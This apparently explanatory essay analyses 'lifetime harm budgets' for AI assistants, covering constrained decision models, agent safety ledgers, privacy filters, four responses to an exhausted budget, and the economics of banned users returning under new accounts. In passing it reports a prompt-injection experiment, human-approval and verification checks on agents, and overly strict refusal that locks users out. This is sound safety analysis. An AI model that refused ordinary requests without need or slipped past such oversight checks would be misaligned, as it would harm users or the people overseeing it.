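# What an AI assistant should do when a user's lifetime harm budget runs out

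## What a lifetime harm budget is and how it runs out

A lifetime harm budget is a cap on the total harm that an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude may cause to one person, or let one person cause, over all of their dealings. Every interaction uses some of the budget, and the amount used is called the charge. The budget is exhausted when the accumulated charges equal the cap. From then on, the assistant needs a rule for how to treat that person. It could turn them away permanently, offer them less, restore the budget after someone reviews the record, or hand the matter to a human.

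Most safety checks judge one reply at a time, so they can miss harms that develop over many replies. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for users' well-being, relays accounts from families who describe weeks of growing reliance, social withdrawal and lost sleep, but rarely a single catastrophic answer. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine a milder case in which a user keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no content rule, but the user slowly finds it harder to consider other interpretations.

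To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the budget is 1, the user brings up the quarrel once a week, and each agreeable reply has a 10% chance of doing harm of size 0.2. Each reply then uses up 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the budget. After fifty weeks the budget is gone, although no week looked worse than any other.

The 0.02 is an estimate, not an observed amount of harm. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes charges in the same way, as probability of failure times consequence, for AI agents that act on outside systems through software tools. It proves that expected harm from the actions an agent carries out unchecked stays within the budget if every charge is at least as large as the true expected harm at that step. The paper calls this conditional accounting, because a well-calibrated estimate is right on average and therefore too low in some cases. In its simulation, adding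 a budget on tasks of twenty actions raised the share of tasks with a serious harmful side effect from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Once the ledger had filled, the system applied its scrutiny to low-risk actions late in the task. The budgeted version also sent about half as many actions to a human for approval, and the researchers assumed the effectiveness of each safeguard instead of measuring it, so the figures do not carry over to chatbots. The mechanism might, because the request that meets an empty budget is whichever one comes next, and it may be harmless.

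Adding up harms is a simplification. Li and colleagues point out that a request for information can become more persuasive once trust has developed, and that a later reply can repair an earlier mistake, which a total that only rises would miss. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare a user who raises signs of mental health trouble ten times in one conversation with a user who does so across ten weekly sessions. A simple sum would be the same for both, although the first user may be curious and the second may be at higher risk. The meaning of an old entry can also change. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) gives the example of someone who at first enjoys food recommendations tailored to their culture and later sees them as stereotyping. A usable record would need dated entries and a way to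 correct them.

### Harm to the user and harm through the user

The definition covers both harm to the user and harm to other people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, includes both in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its explanation of the document that sets out how its models should behave. It lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its goals. The two kinds of harm call for different responses when a budget runs out.

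On one reading, the budget limits how much harm the assistant does to the user. This includes bad advice, fostered dependence, and blunders like the one in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), where a user asks an agent to clean up the desktop and the agent deletes all the files. A user whose budget has run out has therefore been harmed by the product's failures. Cutting them off prevents further harm from the assistant, but it also removes something they may have come to rely on, because of faults that weren't theirs. Repairing the assistant or replacing it with a human fits this reading better than penalizing the user.

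On the other reading, the budget limits the harm a person does to others through the assistant, such as by writing scam letters, harassing someone or planning an attack. Each deduction records misuse, and refusal protects victims outside the conversation. The person also has a motive to come back under another name, which someone harmed by bad advice usually lacks.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, already handles suspected violations by users separately from complaints about the model's output. Under its *Usage Policy*, a suspected violation can lead to a warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination. Users who think the model's output was harmful can report it by e-mail or with a thumbs-down button, and these reports don't lead to penalties on the account.

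Self-harm is both a harm the user causes and a harm the user suffers, since the person who asks for dangerous help is also the person it injures. Other harms affect the user and other people together. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a taxonomy of emotional harms from AI, includes a reduced willingness to resolve conflicts with other people, which hurts both the user and the people around them. Still, counting every harm toward a single total would be a poor design, because a suicidal teenager who reached the same total as a fraudster could receive the sanction meant for the fraudster.

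### The budget as a formula

Researchers usually write a problem of this kind as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a model of sequential choice that maximises reward while keeping total cost under a limit. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version that, without its discount on later rewards and with the sums written out, reads:

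$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+r(s_1,a_1)+\dots+r(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(s_0,a_0)+c(s_1,a_1)+\dots+c(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\big]\le B$$

For an assistant, the subscripts number the interactions from 0, and T is the total number of interactions. The state s_t is the situation at interaction t, including the conversation so far, and a_t is what the assistant does then. The policy π is the rule that picks actions from situations. The reward r measures how useful the action was, and c is the charge against the budget B. 𝔼 is the average over all the ways events could unfold under the policy.

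Work on language models has applied these methods at other scales. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats every token, roughly a word fragment, as one action. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) uses a harm budget as a ceiling on the average rate of harmful responses during training. Lowering that ceiling from 0.20 to 0.05 cut harmful answers on held-out tests from 12.0% to 6.5%. Neither paper tracks harm by individual user. *SeqRoute* (2026) comes closer, with a budget that covers a whole conversation and ends it on reaching zero. However, that budget limits computing cost rather than harm, and it applies to each session separately, so a user who runs out loses one conversation.

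Charges too small to notice in a session can use up a lifetime budget. If each message adds an average charge of 0.001, which could come entirely from a filter's false alarms, a session of twenty messages uses 0.02. With a budget of 1, someone who sends fifty messages a day runs out in twenty days, and someone who sends two a day lasts well over a year. As long as every message carries some positive average charge, every finite budget eventually runs out, and the heaviest users run out first whether or not they did anything wrong.

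A literal lifetime budget needs the undiscounted sum of harm, which the standard formulations don't use. The usual CMDP, as in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026), multiplies the harm at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and one step a day, harm a year from now counts for less than 3% of the same harm today. Harm of 1 a day, continued forever, then adds up to only 100, so a budget of 100 never runs out. Discounting is convenient for proofs, but an injury in the second year hurts as much as one in the first. Another variant, in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), limits the average harm per step, which restrains the rate of harm but places no ceiling on the total.

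A lifetime harm budget must also limit the harm to each user, not just the average. If one user in a hundred suffers 100 units of harm and the rest suffer none, the average is 1, so a budget of 1 holds in expectation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about industrial plants, where a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) offers only statistical guarantees and does not forbid individual violations. A cap for each person is stricter and closer to the constraint in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), which requires total damage to stay within the budget on every run.

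### The nearest thing in use

No known deployed assistant keeps a literal lifetime harm budget. The closest practice is to warn users and then ban them if they keep violating the rules. OpenAI tells users that it may permanently close their accounts if violations continue after a warning. Anthropic lists repeated violations among its grounds for a ban in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, and for customers who build on its models, it ties warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. Both companies evidently count something over time, but neither publishes a unit of harm, a total or a balance that a user could check. Any harm recorded would be an estimate, since OpenAI's automated tools look for content that "may be harmful" (*How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*).

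Memory is another obstacle to keeping a lifetime budget. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI keeps these notes only for a limited time, so they can't serve as a lifetime record. The limit is sensible because a record long enough to support a lifetime total would hold a great deal of sensitive material about people who never harmed anyone.

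Outsiders cannot rule out that users have a hidden running score. AppleInsider.ru's *За что на самом деле блокируют в Claude* relays a theory from a Chinese forum that every Claude account has a secret trust rating and is banned when the rating drops below a threshold. The article presents this as users' guesswork and notes that Anthropic does not disclose its algorithms. The supposed rating would mostly track signs of fraud, such as changing network addresses and unusual payment cards, so even if it exists, it is not very similar to a harm budget.

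### Four responses to exhaustion

Permanent refusal means the assistant never serves the person again, on any topic. This is a much larger step than declining a request or closing a chat. Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* explains that in most cases the user can start a new one straight away.

Under degraded service, the person can keep using the assistant, but with fewer functions, only for lower-risk tasks, or with a weaker model. Someone who used up the budget by writing phishing e-mails might still get help with a recipe but no longer be able to run an agent that sends messages.

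With reset after review, someone examines the record and then restores some or all of the budget. A suspension that ends on a set date without this review is a timed refusal, because nobody has checked whether the charges were right or whether anything has changed.

Escalation to a human means that a person makes the decision, or at least knows about it. That person may be a reviewer, a contact the user chose in advance, or someone at a crisis service or the police. Unlike a reset, escalation may leave the budget at zero while that person deals with the case. OpenAI describes a process like this in *Our commitment to community safety*. It investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, sometimes contacts others who are well placed to help, and notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

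These options are easy to combine. The California Assembly's *AB 1988*, a bill on companion chatbots, combines a temporary refusal with a referral. It defines a "crisis interruption pause" in which the chatbot stops its conversational replies and encourages the user to seek human support. The options can also be used in sequence. For instance, an assistant could start by reducing its functions, have the case reviewed after a month, and refuse permanently only if the reviewer finds deliberate misuse.

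### What counts against a response

Lock-out harm is the harm that losing access causes, to the user or to others. It should be counted alongside the charges, because a budget that prevents 1 unit of harm by causing 3 increases total harm. New-account evasion means escaping an exhausted budget by returning under a new identity, which can work because the ledger is tied to an account even though the budget is defined for a person. Anthropic's policy forbids using a different account to get around a ban, which implies that people can do it. No-fault exhaustion means running out through false charges, heavy use, vulnerability or other people's actions. A single incident can involve more than one of these problems. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* describes how a payments company lost more than 60 accounts at once to what its technology chief later called a false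 positive.

The evidence on this is uneven. Mathematical models show what follows from their assumptions, but not whether real charges satisfy them. Experiments on language models show how a model treats a user with a bad record, but Li and colleagues stress that simulated distress does not establish what happens to people. Evidence about people comes from randomised trials and studies of real chat logs. Randomised trials can isolate causes, as Mitchell and colleagues note, but they typically last only weeks. Chat-log studies cover natural use but cannot separate cause from coincidence. One four-week trial that Li and colleagues discuss found no significant effect from the types of chatbot and conversation it assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but the trial did not randomise the amount of use, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. A budget that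 charged for each hour of use would therefore count a correlation as harm.

Company records show how many accounts are banned. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* puts its bans for the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million accounts, though the accompanying appeal figures can reveal only mistakes that someone contested. News reports prove that a failure can happen but give little evidence of how often. Gambling limits and penalty points for drivers provide years of data on people who reached a cumulative limit, which AI companies do not offer. The comparison is weakest on evasion, because a banned AI user can sign up again with another e-mail address, while a disqualified driver cannot get a new licence that way.

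## What constrained decision models say to do at zero budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps total harm under a limit set by its designer. If the limit must hold for every person, then at zero budget the assistant may take only actions that cannot add harm, and in some situations no such action exists. A CMDP that limits only average harm has no rule for a person who has reached the limit.

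### Limits on average harm

Suppose an assistant keeps average harm within a limit of 1, but one user has already suffered 1.3. The limit applies to the average, not to any one user's total, so it gives no reason to treat this user differently from now on.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) show in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that the best policy under a limit on average harm maximises reward minus a penalty for each unit of harm. The penalty depends on the whole problem as it looks at the start, and it stays the same in every situation that can arise later. A user with a clean record and a user far over the limit would therefore get the same answer to the same request. Castellano and colleagues likewise note that, under a limit on expected totals, a policy that ignores history can do as well as one that uses it.

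Solving the problem again from the present moment does not fix this. Applying the original limit of 1 to the user's future resets the budget without review. Subtracting the 1.3 they have already suffered leaves a limit of −0.3, and no policy can cause less than zero harm, so the problem has no solution.

Limits on averages also lead to odd choices partway through a process. Chong and colleagues analyse a 1996 example from Haviv in which a process has a 50% chance of drifting into a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a choice between an option that earns 10 per step and one that earns 20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of bad time is 12.5%. Choosing the higher-earning option would make that share 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%, so the policy has to choose the lower-earning one. Yet a process that reaches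 the choice has already avoided the bad region, and 10% is below the limit. Chong and colleagues calculate that the limit in force at that point is only 5%, because the average still counts the bad time in the branch that didn't happen. An assistant under such a limit would give one user worse service because of harm that happened to somebody else.

The error can also go in the other direction. In a variant that Chong and colleagues call "squander or save", a person must keep the expected share of time they spend broke under 30%, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the best policy after a win is to squander the money, because a win is so unlikely that what follows barely changes the average. By the same logic, a limit on average harm would let an assistant do almost anything to a sufficiently rare kind of user.

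*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) closes much of this gap by imposing the limit again at every later point. Given the agent's current beliefs, the harm so far plus the expected future harm must stay within the original limit, so low-harm histories can no longer make up for high-harm ones. Once the budget is used up, expected future harm must be zero. The agent can still exceed the budget if it is wrong about its situation, which is a large exception for a chatbot whose only information about its users is what they type.

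### Adding the remaining budget to the state

In the model of Castellano and colleagues, where the limit must hold on every run, each step does either one unit of damage or none. They write Δ for the total budget and D₁, D₂ and so on for the damage at each step, and they give the agent a running balance:

$$K_t=\Delta-(D_1+D_2+\dots+D_t)$$

The state then has two parts, the situation and the balance K, and the agent chooses its action by looking at both.

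A small example shows why the agent needs to see its remaining budget, K. The agent can go left, which earns a reward, does one unit of damage and returns it to the same position. It can also go right, which ends the run. With a budget of 5, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. An agent that sees only its position cannot follow this plan, because its position is the same each time. The only rule based on position that never breaks the limit is to go right immediately, which earns the least. An agent that can also see K can go left while K is above zero and right when K reaches zero.

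Castellano and colleagues compare this with the best policy under an average limit of 5, which goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. In their simulation, the policy with a balance did exactly 5 units of damage in every run, while damage under the average limit varied widely. The average-limit policy exceeds 5 units whenever it goes left six times in a row, which has a probability of (5/6)⁶, or about 33%.

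For richer problems, they define the minimal budget k* of an action. This is the smallest balance at which the agent can take the action and still be certain of never exceeding the cap:

$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big]$$

Here s′ runs over every situation that could follow action a in situation s, and d is 1 if damage is possible on the way there and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers the worst outcome, and the minimum corresponds to the agent then continuing as safely as it can. A policy is safe exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the current balance.

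An action's minimal budget covers any later harm it could commit the assistant to, as well as the harm it does immediately. In an invented example, starting to guide someone off sleeping pills does no harm by itself, but continuing and stopping halfway could each do one unit of harm. Starting therefore has a minimal budget of 1, and an assistant with an empty budget must not start.

At a balance of zero, the agent may take only actions with a minimal budget of zero, which cannot do damage now and always leave a harmless way to continue. Such an action may not exist. Castellano and colleagues define a set of unsafe states in which every action needs more than the available budget. Even refusing to answer has a positive minimal budget if losing access can hurt someone, and an assistant at zero then has no permitted action.

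The formula for k* depends only on whether damage is possible, not on how likely it is. This makes minimal budgets quick to learn, since the agent has to discover which outcomes can occur but not how often they do. The formula suits an assistant badly, because almost any answer could conceivably hurt somebody. Almost every answer would therefore have a positive minimal budget, and if harm remains possible in every future conversation, no finite budget is enough. Subtracting estimated harm from the budget avoids this problem while the budget lasts. At zero the problem returns, because a request with an estimated harm of 0.001 exceeds the budget just as one with an estimated harm of 1 does.

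A balance can also fall below zero, for instance when someone corrects an old charge upward. Castellano and colleagues count this as failure, and no later action can repair it, because total damage never decreases. Designers who expect such corrections need to add a rule for negative balances, and the simplest is to keep applying the rule for zero.

A limit that applies to every run can be impossible to meet from the start. In Haviv's example, half of all runs enter the region where 20% of the time is bad, whatever the agent does, so no policy keeps every run under 12.5%. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to the consequences of decisions the agent controls. On that principle, a harm budget would exclude harm the assistant could not have prevented, including some of the harm other people cause through a user's account.

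### Stopping at exhaustion

The simplest design ends the process when the budget runs out. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act in episodes, such as a video game player with a health bar or a robot running on one battery charge. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps or when its total cost exceeds the budget, and the next episode starts with a full budget. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which one budget covers all episodes and an agent that exceeds it earns nothing in the remaining ones. For an assistant, the earlier design corresponds to permanent refusal, and starting each episode with a full budget corresponds to an automatic refill.

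They give two small examples, both with a budget of 0.5. In one, the agent can take a safe action that costs exactly 0.5 and leads to a reward of 0.5, or gamble on an action that costs either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and leads to a reward of 0.8. The gamble costs 0.5 on average, so an algorithm designed for average limits will choose it. But if overspending ends the episode, the agent collects the 0.8 only half the time, so the gamble is worth 0.4 and the safe action is better.

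The other example is meant to show why an agent needs to know how much of its budget is left. The first move costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a zero-cost action with a reward of 0.5 and an action that costs 0.5 and has a reward of 1. The published numbers don't quite work, because a first move that costs 1 exceeds the budget of 0.5 and ends the episode, so the agent only makes the choice when its full budget is left. Changing that cost from 1 to 0.5 fixes the example. The agent should then take the action with the reward of 1 if it has 0.5 left, and the zero-cost action if it has nothing left.

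This last step assumes that an agent with exactly zero left may continue, but Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their description ends an episode when costs exceed the budget, which allows zero-cost actions at a balance of zero, and the safe action in the gambling example relies on that. But their formula for the value of a policy assigns 0 as soon as the balance reaches zero. A user who has exhausted their harm budget would get limited service under the description and none under the formula.

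Assigning a value of 0 to a stopped agent also implies that stopping does no harm. That is reasonable for a game character, but for a user who is harmed by being locked out, the value would be negative. A good policy would then use the budget more carefully to avoid running out.

Chen and colleagues also note that hard budgets are very sensitive to small errors. Suppose three actions would use slightly less than the remaining budget, exactly all of it, and slightly more, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. A tiny error in the balance changes which action is best. One remedy they suggest is to replace the hard stop with a penalty proportional to the amount over budget. This would also give the assistant a rule for when the budget runs out, since it could serve any request whose benefit exceeds the penalty for its harm, but total harm would then have no limit.

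*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stopping rule for language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Before each step, the system samples possible outputs, estimates the risk of each and gives the most weight to the worst. If the resulting risk is below the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. If it equals the remaining budget, the step goes ahead and the task then stops. If it is higher, the system rules out that action and tries another. After a few failed attempts, such as three, it returns a fixed safe reply and ends the task.

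In one of their experiments, with malicious instructions in the prompt and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model, attacks succeeded 48.40% of the time with the full system and 81.25% without the budget limit. Performance without attacks was nearly the same, at 94.75% and 94.50%. Smaller budgets blocked more dangerous steps but also rejected more harmless ones. These budgets each cover a single task, so a user loses only that task if the system stops too early, whereas under a lifetime budget the user would also lose every later task.

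*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) comes closer to a budget for each person. It covers groups of AI agents that take actions nobody can fully undo, such as moving money or deleting data. It keeps one cumulative account for each principal, the person or organisation the agents work for, and blocks any action that would overdraw it. In a controlled study, checks on individual actions let the agents exceed the risk limit by up to 48 times, while the budget kept every correctly charged run within the limit. Blocking an action is milder than ending the service, because actions with smaller charges may still fit within the remaining budget. The guarantee depends on correct charges, though, and Mohammadi calls setting those charges the central open problem, because effects vary in kind, agents may misreport them, and several losses can have the same cause.

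### Tightening the limit on each action

Tomashevskiy spreads the budget over the remaining steps instead of waiting for it to run out. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) sets a maximum cost for the next action:

$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}$$

B is the total budget, C_t is the cost so far, and T − t is the number of steps left. The full version adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and lowers the threshold τ_t further in dense or changing traffic. If the agent's proposed action costs more than τ_t, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

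With a budget of 1 and 100 interactions to go, the threshold is 0.01. If the first 50 interactions use none of the budget, the threshold rises to 1/50 = 0.02. If each uses exactly 0.01, it stays at 0.01. The part of the threshold that comes from the budget falls only if an allowed action uses more than its estimate. For example, if the first reply is estimated at 0.01 but uses 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.5/99, or about 0.005, and later requests estimated at 0.01 no longer pass. If the estimates are accurate, the budget cannot run out before the last interaction unless it was empty from the start, so the user gets restricted service early on instead of a sudden stop later.

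If the budget runs out, the threshold is zero and only actions that add no harm pass. If the balance becomes negative, no action passes. Tomashevskiy's proofs avoid this case by assuming that a safe enough fallback action always exists. A car in a simulator can usually brake or keep its distance, but when an assistant is talking to someone in distress, every possible reply may carry some risk, and so may silence.

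Across four simulated driving tasks, CPSS reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a drop of 91.6%, with reductions of 83.8% to 96.3% on individual tasks. The baseline was the same driving policy without a shield, so the result shows that filtering actions prevents collisions, but not how much the budget adds over a fixed threshold. The experiments also used few random seeds, and they measured cost mostly by closeness to other vehicles, which is much easier to measure than harm from a conversation.

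A lifetime budget is also difficult to apply because nobody knows how many interactions a person has left. If the designer assumes 10,000, a budget of 1 gives a starting threshold of 0.0001, and the assistant would refuse many ordinary requests from someone who has never caused or suffered any harm.

### Sending actions to a check

CASEL, Zhang and colleagues' system, keeps working when its budget runs out. An optional ledger adds up the charges for actions the agent carries out directly. If the next action's charge would push the total over the budget, the system sends that action through a check, such as verification, a sandbox trial or human approval, instead of carrying it out directly. For example, if the budget is 0.08 and the total is 0.079, even a database lookup with a charge of 0.002 has to go through verification.

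The system can go on like this indefinitely because checked actions add nothing to the ledger, even though they still do some harm. The simulation assumes that verification leaves 42% of failures in place, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. With a budget of 0.08, checked actions caused about half of all harm. When the ledger is full, unchecked actions have used up the budget, but total harm keeps rising.

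The ledger's guarantee holds only if every charge is at least as high as the true expected harm. In the simulation, the charge was too low for 54% of the actions that the system carried out directly. Actual harm from these actions exceeded the budget by only 10% when the budget was 0.04 and by 2% when it was 0.08, so the errors must have been mostly small or must have largely cancelled out. Raising every charge to a safe upper bound would restore the guarantee, but it would also use up the budget sooner.

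Zhang and colleagues tested a range of budgets, and the version without a ledger did better throughout, so an unlucky choice of budget does not explain the ledger's poor results. They leave the ledger out of the default configuration. In their simulation, choosing checks by the risk of each action worked better than choosing them by how much of the budget earlier actions had used.

### Privacy filters

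Data privacy has the most developed theory of what to do when a budget runs out. Differential privacy limits how much the answer to a query can reveal about any one person's data. In its simplest form, each query has a number ε, and a smaller ε means the answer reveals less. A privacy filter, which sits between the analyst and the data, answers queries as long as the sum of their ε values stays within the budget, and halts the interaction when the next query would exceed it (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*). The guarantee holds even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

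The stopping rule for privacy budgets resembles the one for harm budgets, but the amounts deducted are much more reliable. The designer of a privacy query adds a known amount of random noise and can prove an upper limit on what the answer reveals. This satisfies the condition that failed for more than half of CASEL's direct actions. Adding noise to medical advice would not let anyone prove an upper limit on the harm it does.

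Even with proven limits, a plain sum can overstate the total charge. For queries protected by noise from a normal distribution, the total is the square root of the sum of the squared charges. A hundred such queries at 0.1 each therefore total 1, whereas with a plain sum they would total 10 and the analyst would have to stop far too early.

More exact accounting can also fail. Regehr and colleagues examine filters that track each query's full privacy profile instead of a single number. They show that the worst-case loss obeys a Bellman equation, which takes the worst combination of the next query's loss and everything the filter would still allow afterward. From this they prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, exact accounting keeps the loss within every possible budget only when all combinations of the permitted queries can be ranked from least to most revealing. Most realistic sets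 of queries don't meet this condition, and an analyst who adapts to earlier answers can then learn more than the budget allows. For one widely used type of filter, they show that the excess is modest. Chatbot users also adapt, since they see each reply before writing the next message, so a harm budget with exact accounting could have the same weakness.

Real systems that run out of privacy budget stop only temporarily. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that let advertisers measure whether ads lead to purchases without tracking individual people. One design, from Meta and Mozilla, refuses an advertiser's further queries until the budget refreshes, for instance the next day. This limits the privacy loss between refreshes, but the total can grow as long as the refreshes continue.

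Cookie Monster, which Tholoniat and colleagues built into Chrome, keeps a separate budget on each user's device for each advertiser and each period, such as a week. When the budget for a week is gone, the device still sends reports but leaves out that week's data and fills any gaps with empty values. The system hides this from the advertiser because the remaining budget would itself reveal something about the user. The missing data can bias the advertiser's statistics. The researchers offer an extra query that estimates how many reports may be affected, but it also uses some of the budget.

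An assistant could likewise give weaker answers to a user whose budget has run out, without telling them. Advertisers expect errors in their statistics and can discard a doubtful figure, but a person who doesn't know that an answer is deliberately poor may act on it.

In Cookie Monster, a device also deducts nothing from its budget if it holds no data relevant to a query. The researchers prove that this is correct because the device's data cannot affect the result. An assistant can likewise deduct nothing for recipes and spelling corrections, but this rests on a judgement, not a proof, that the harm is small enough to ignore.

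### The four responses in numbers

To compare the four responses, suppose that a person has exhausted their harm budget and then makes 100 more requests, each with a benefit of 1. Ninety-five are ordinary, with an expected harm of 0.01 each, and five are risky, with an expected harm of 1 each. Serving all of them would bring a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 5.95.

- **Permanent refusal** brings no benefit and, for the moment, no harm.
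- **Degraded service** answers only the ordinary requests. The benefit is 95 and the harm is 95 × 0.01 = 0.95.
- **Reset after review** costs 5 for the review and grants 2 new units of budget. The ordinary requests use 0.95, and the remaining 1.05 is enough for one risky request. The benefit is 96 − 5 = 91 and the harm is 1.95.
- **Escalation to a human** sends each risky request to a person, at a cost of 0.5, who reduces its expected harm to 0.1. The benefit is 100 − 2.5 = 97.5 and the harm is 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45.

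Suppose permanent refusal also causes a lock-out harm of 3, perhaps because the person relied on the assistant to understand letters from their doctor.

| Response | Benefit after costs | Harm without lock-out harm | Harm with lock-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent refusal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Degraded service | 95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reset after review | 91 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Escalation to a human | 97.5 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

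Refusal goes from the least harmful option to the most harmful, as it would with any lock-out harm above 1.95. It still does less harm than serving all 100 requests without restrictions, so the example supports some restriction once the budget runs out, but not total refusal.

Escalation produces 2.5 more units of benefit and 0.5 more units of harm than degraded service, so it is better if a unit of harm counts for less than 5 units of benefit. Its advantage also depends on how much human review reduces harm. If review reduced the harm of a risky request only to 0.5 units, escalation would cause 0.95 + 2.5 = 3.45 units of harm, more than refusal causes with lock-out harm included.

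Degraded service depends on telling ordinary requests from risky ones. Mistaking one risky request for an ordinary one adds a unit of harm, which is more than all 95 ordinary requests cause together, and brings the total to 1.95.

The reset does worse than degraded service on both benefit and harm, but the example's assumptions put it at a disadvantage. The review reduces benefit by 5 and makes room for only one extra request, so the reset would yield more benefit than degraded service only if that reduction were less than 1. The example also assumes that all the old charges were correct, so it doesn't count the benefit of restoring budget the person should never have lost if a reviewer found that many were false.

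None of the three responses that keep serving the person fits within a budget of zero. Even the ordinary requests together cause 0.95 units of harm, so a strict limit would rule out every one of them. To provide any service after the budget runs out, the designer has to grant a second allowance or exempt some class of actions from the limit. A second allowance sets a higher ceiling on total harm, but the designer must then decide what the assistant should do when that runs out too. An exemption avoids that decision but removes the ceiling. After ten more batches of 95 ordinary requests, the harm from exempt actions would be 9.5 units.

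## Economic theory of new accounts, probation and restored budgets

The numerical comparison of the four responses assumed that a person who runs out of budget keeps making the same requests from the same account. But people react to the rule, and may take more care as the limit approaches or open a new account after reaching it. Economists have modelled both reactions, in countries where drivers lose their licence after too many offences and in online communities where anyone can change names.

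### Newcomers pay for cheap identities

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, model an online community as a repeated game. In each period, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect, which means acting selfishly at the other's expense. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so players stay 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but a player can take a new identifier for free, and nobody can tell that player from a real newcomer.

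Cooperation is easy to sustain when identifiers are permanent. Players trust newcomers and defect only against someone who broke the rules in the previous period. This arrangement fails when new identifiers are free, because a player can cheat, return under a new name and be trusted as a newcomer.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". In some periods veterans defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Let q be the share of periods in which this happens. Cheating gains a player 1. The player is still around in the next period with probability 1 − α. If veterans are collecting dues in that period, returning as a newcomer costs 2 in a meeting with a veteran and 1 in a meeting with another newcomer, or 2 − α on average. In a large community where mistakes are rare, cheating doesn't pay if

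$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,(2-\alpha)\ \ge\ 1$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), q has to be at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58%. The average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is about 0.95. If a fifth leave, the payoff falls to about 0.89, because newcomers then make up more of the community.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better, as long as α is below 0.3, the community is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Newcomers must on average expect lower payoffs than veterans, or some players would cheat and start again as newcomers. Letting veterans take from newcomers creates this gap with the smallest total loss, because the veterans gain part of what the newcomers lose. If players never made mistakes, they could prevent all defection by threatening to stop cooperating for good after a single one, but when mistakes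 happen, one mistyped key would end all cooperation. Letting veterans take from newcomers only after periods in which somebody misbehaved hardly helps, because in a large community somebody slips almost every period.

Honest newcomers face disadvantages outside the model too. Friedman and Resnick relay a 1998 *New York Times* report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, which a supposed 15-year-old had deceived for months. Members then agreed to give a coordinator information to verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

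An assistant's users don't police each other in this way. The company can enforce its rules centrally, which Friedman and Resnick recommend wherever possible, but it still faces the problem they describe if it can't recognise a banned user who returns. A small starting budget is a wasteful form of dues, because dues in the game go from newcomers to veterans, whereas nobody gains when an assistant refuses a newcomer's harmless request. Friedman and Resnick note that low-stakes starts for newcomers are less efficient than transfers, so an assistant's probation would probably waste more than the 5% in the example.

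### When a new account pays off

If every new account starts with the full budget B, a person who opens k accounts can cause up to kB of harm, and permanently refusing an account stops only people who don't open another. A smaller starting budget b lowers this limit to kb, at least until the accounts earn more, but it also restricts honest newcomers to b.

Whether a banned person gains by returning depends on three quantities: the value of renewed access A, the cost of a new identity C, and the value lost on probation P. Evasion pays when

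$$A > C + P$$

Suppose access is worth 100 to a banned user, a new identity costs 5 and probation reduces that value by 20. The user gains 75 by coming back. To prevent that, the cost of a new identity and the loss from probation would have to total at least 100, but then honest newcomers who value the assistant at 100 or less wouldn't gain by signing up either.

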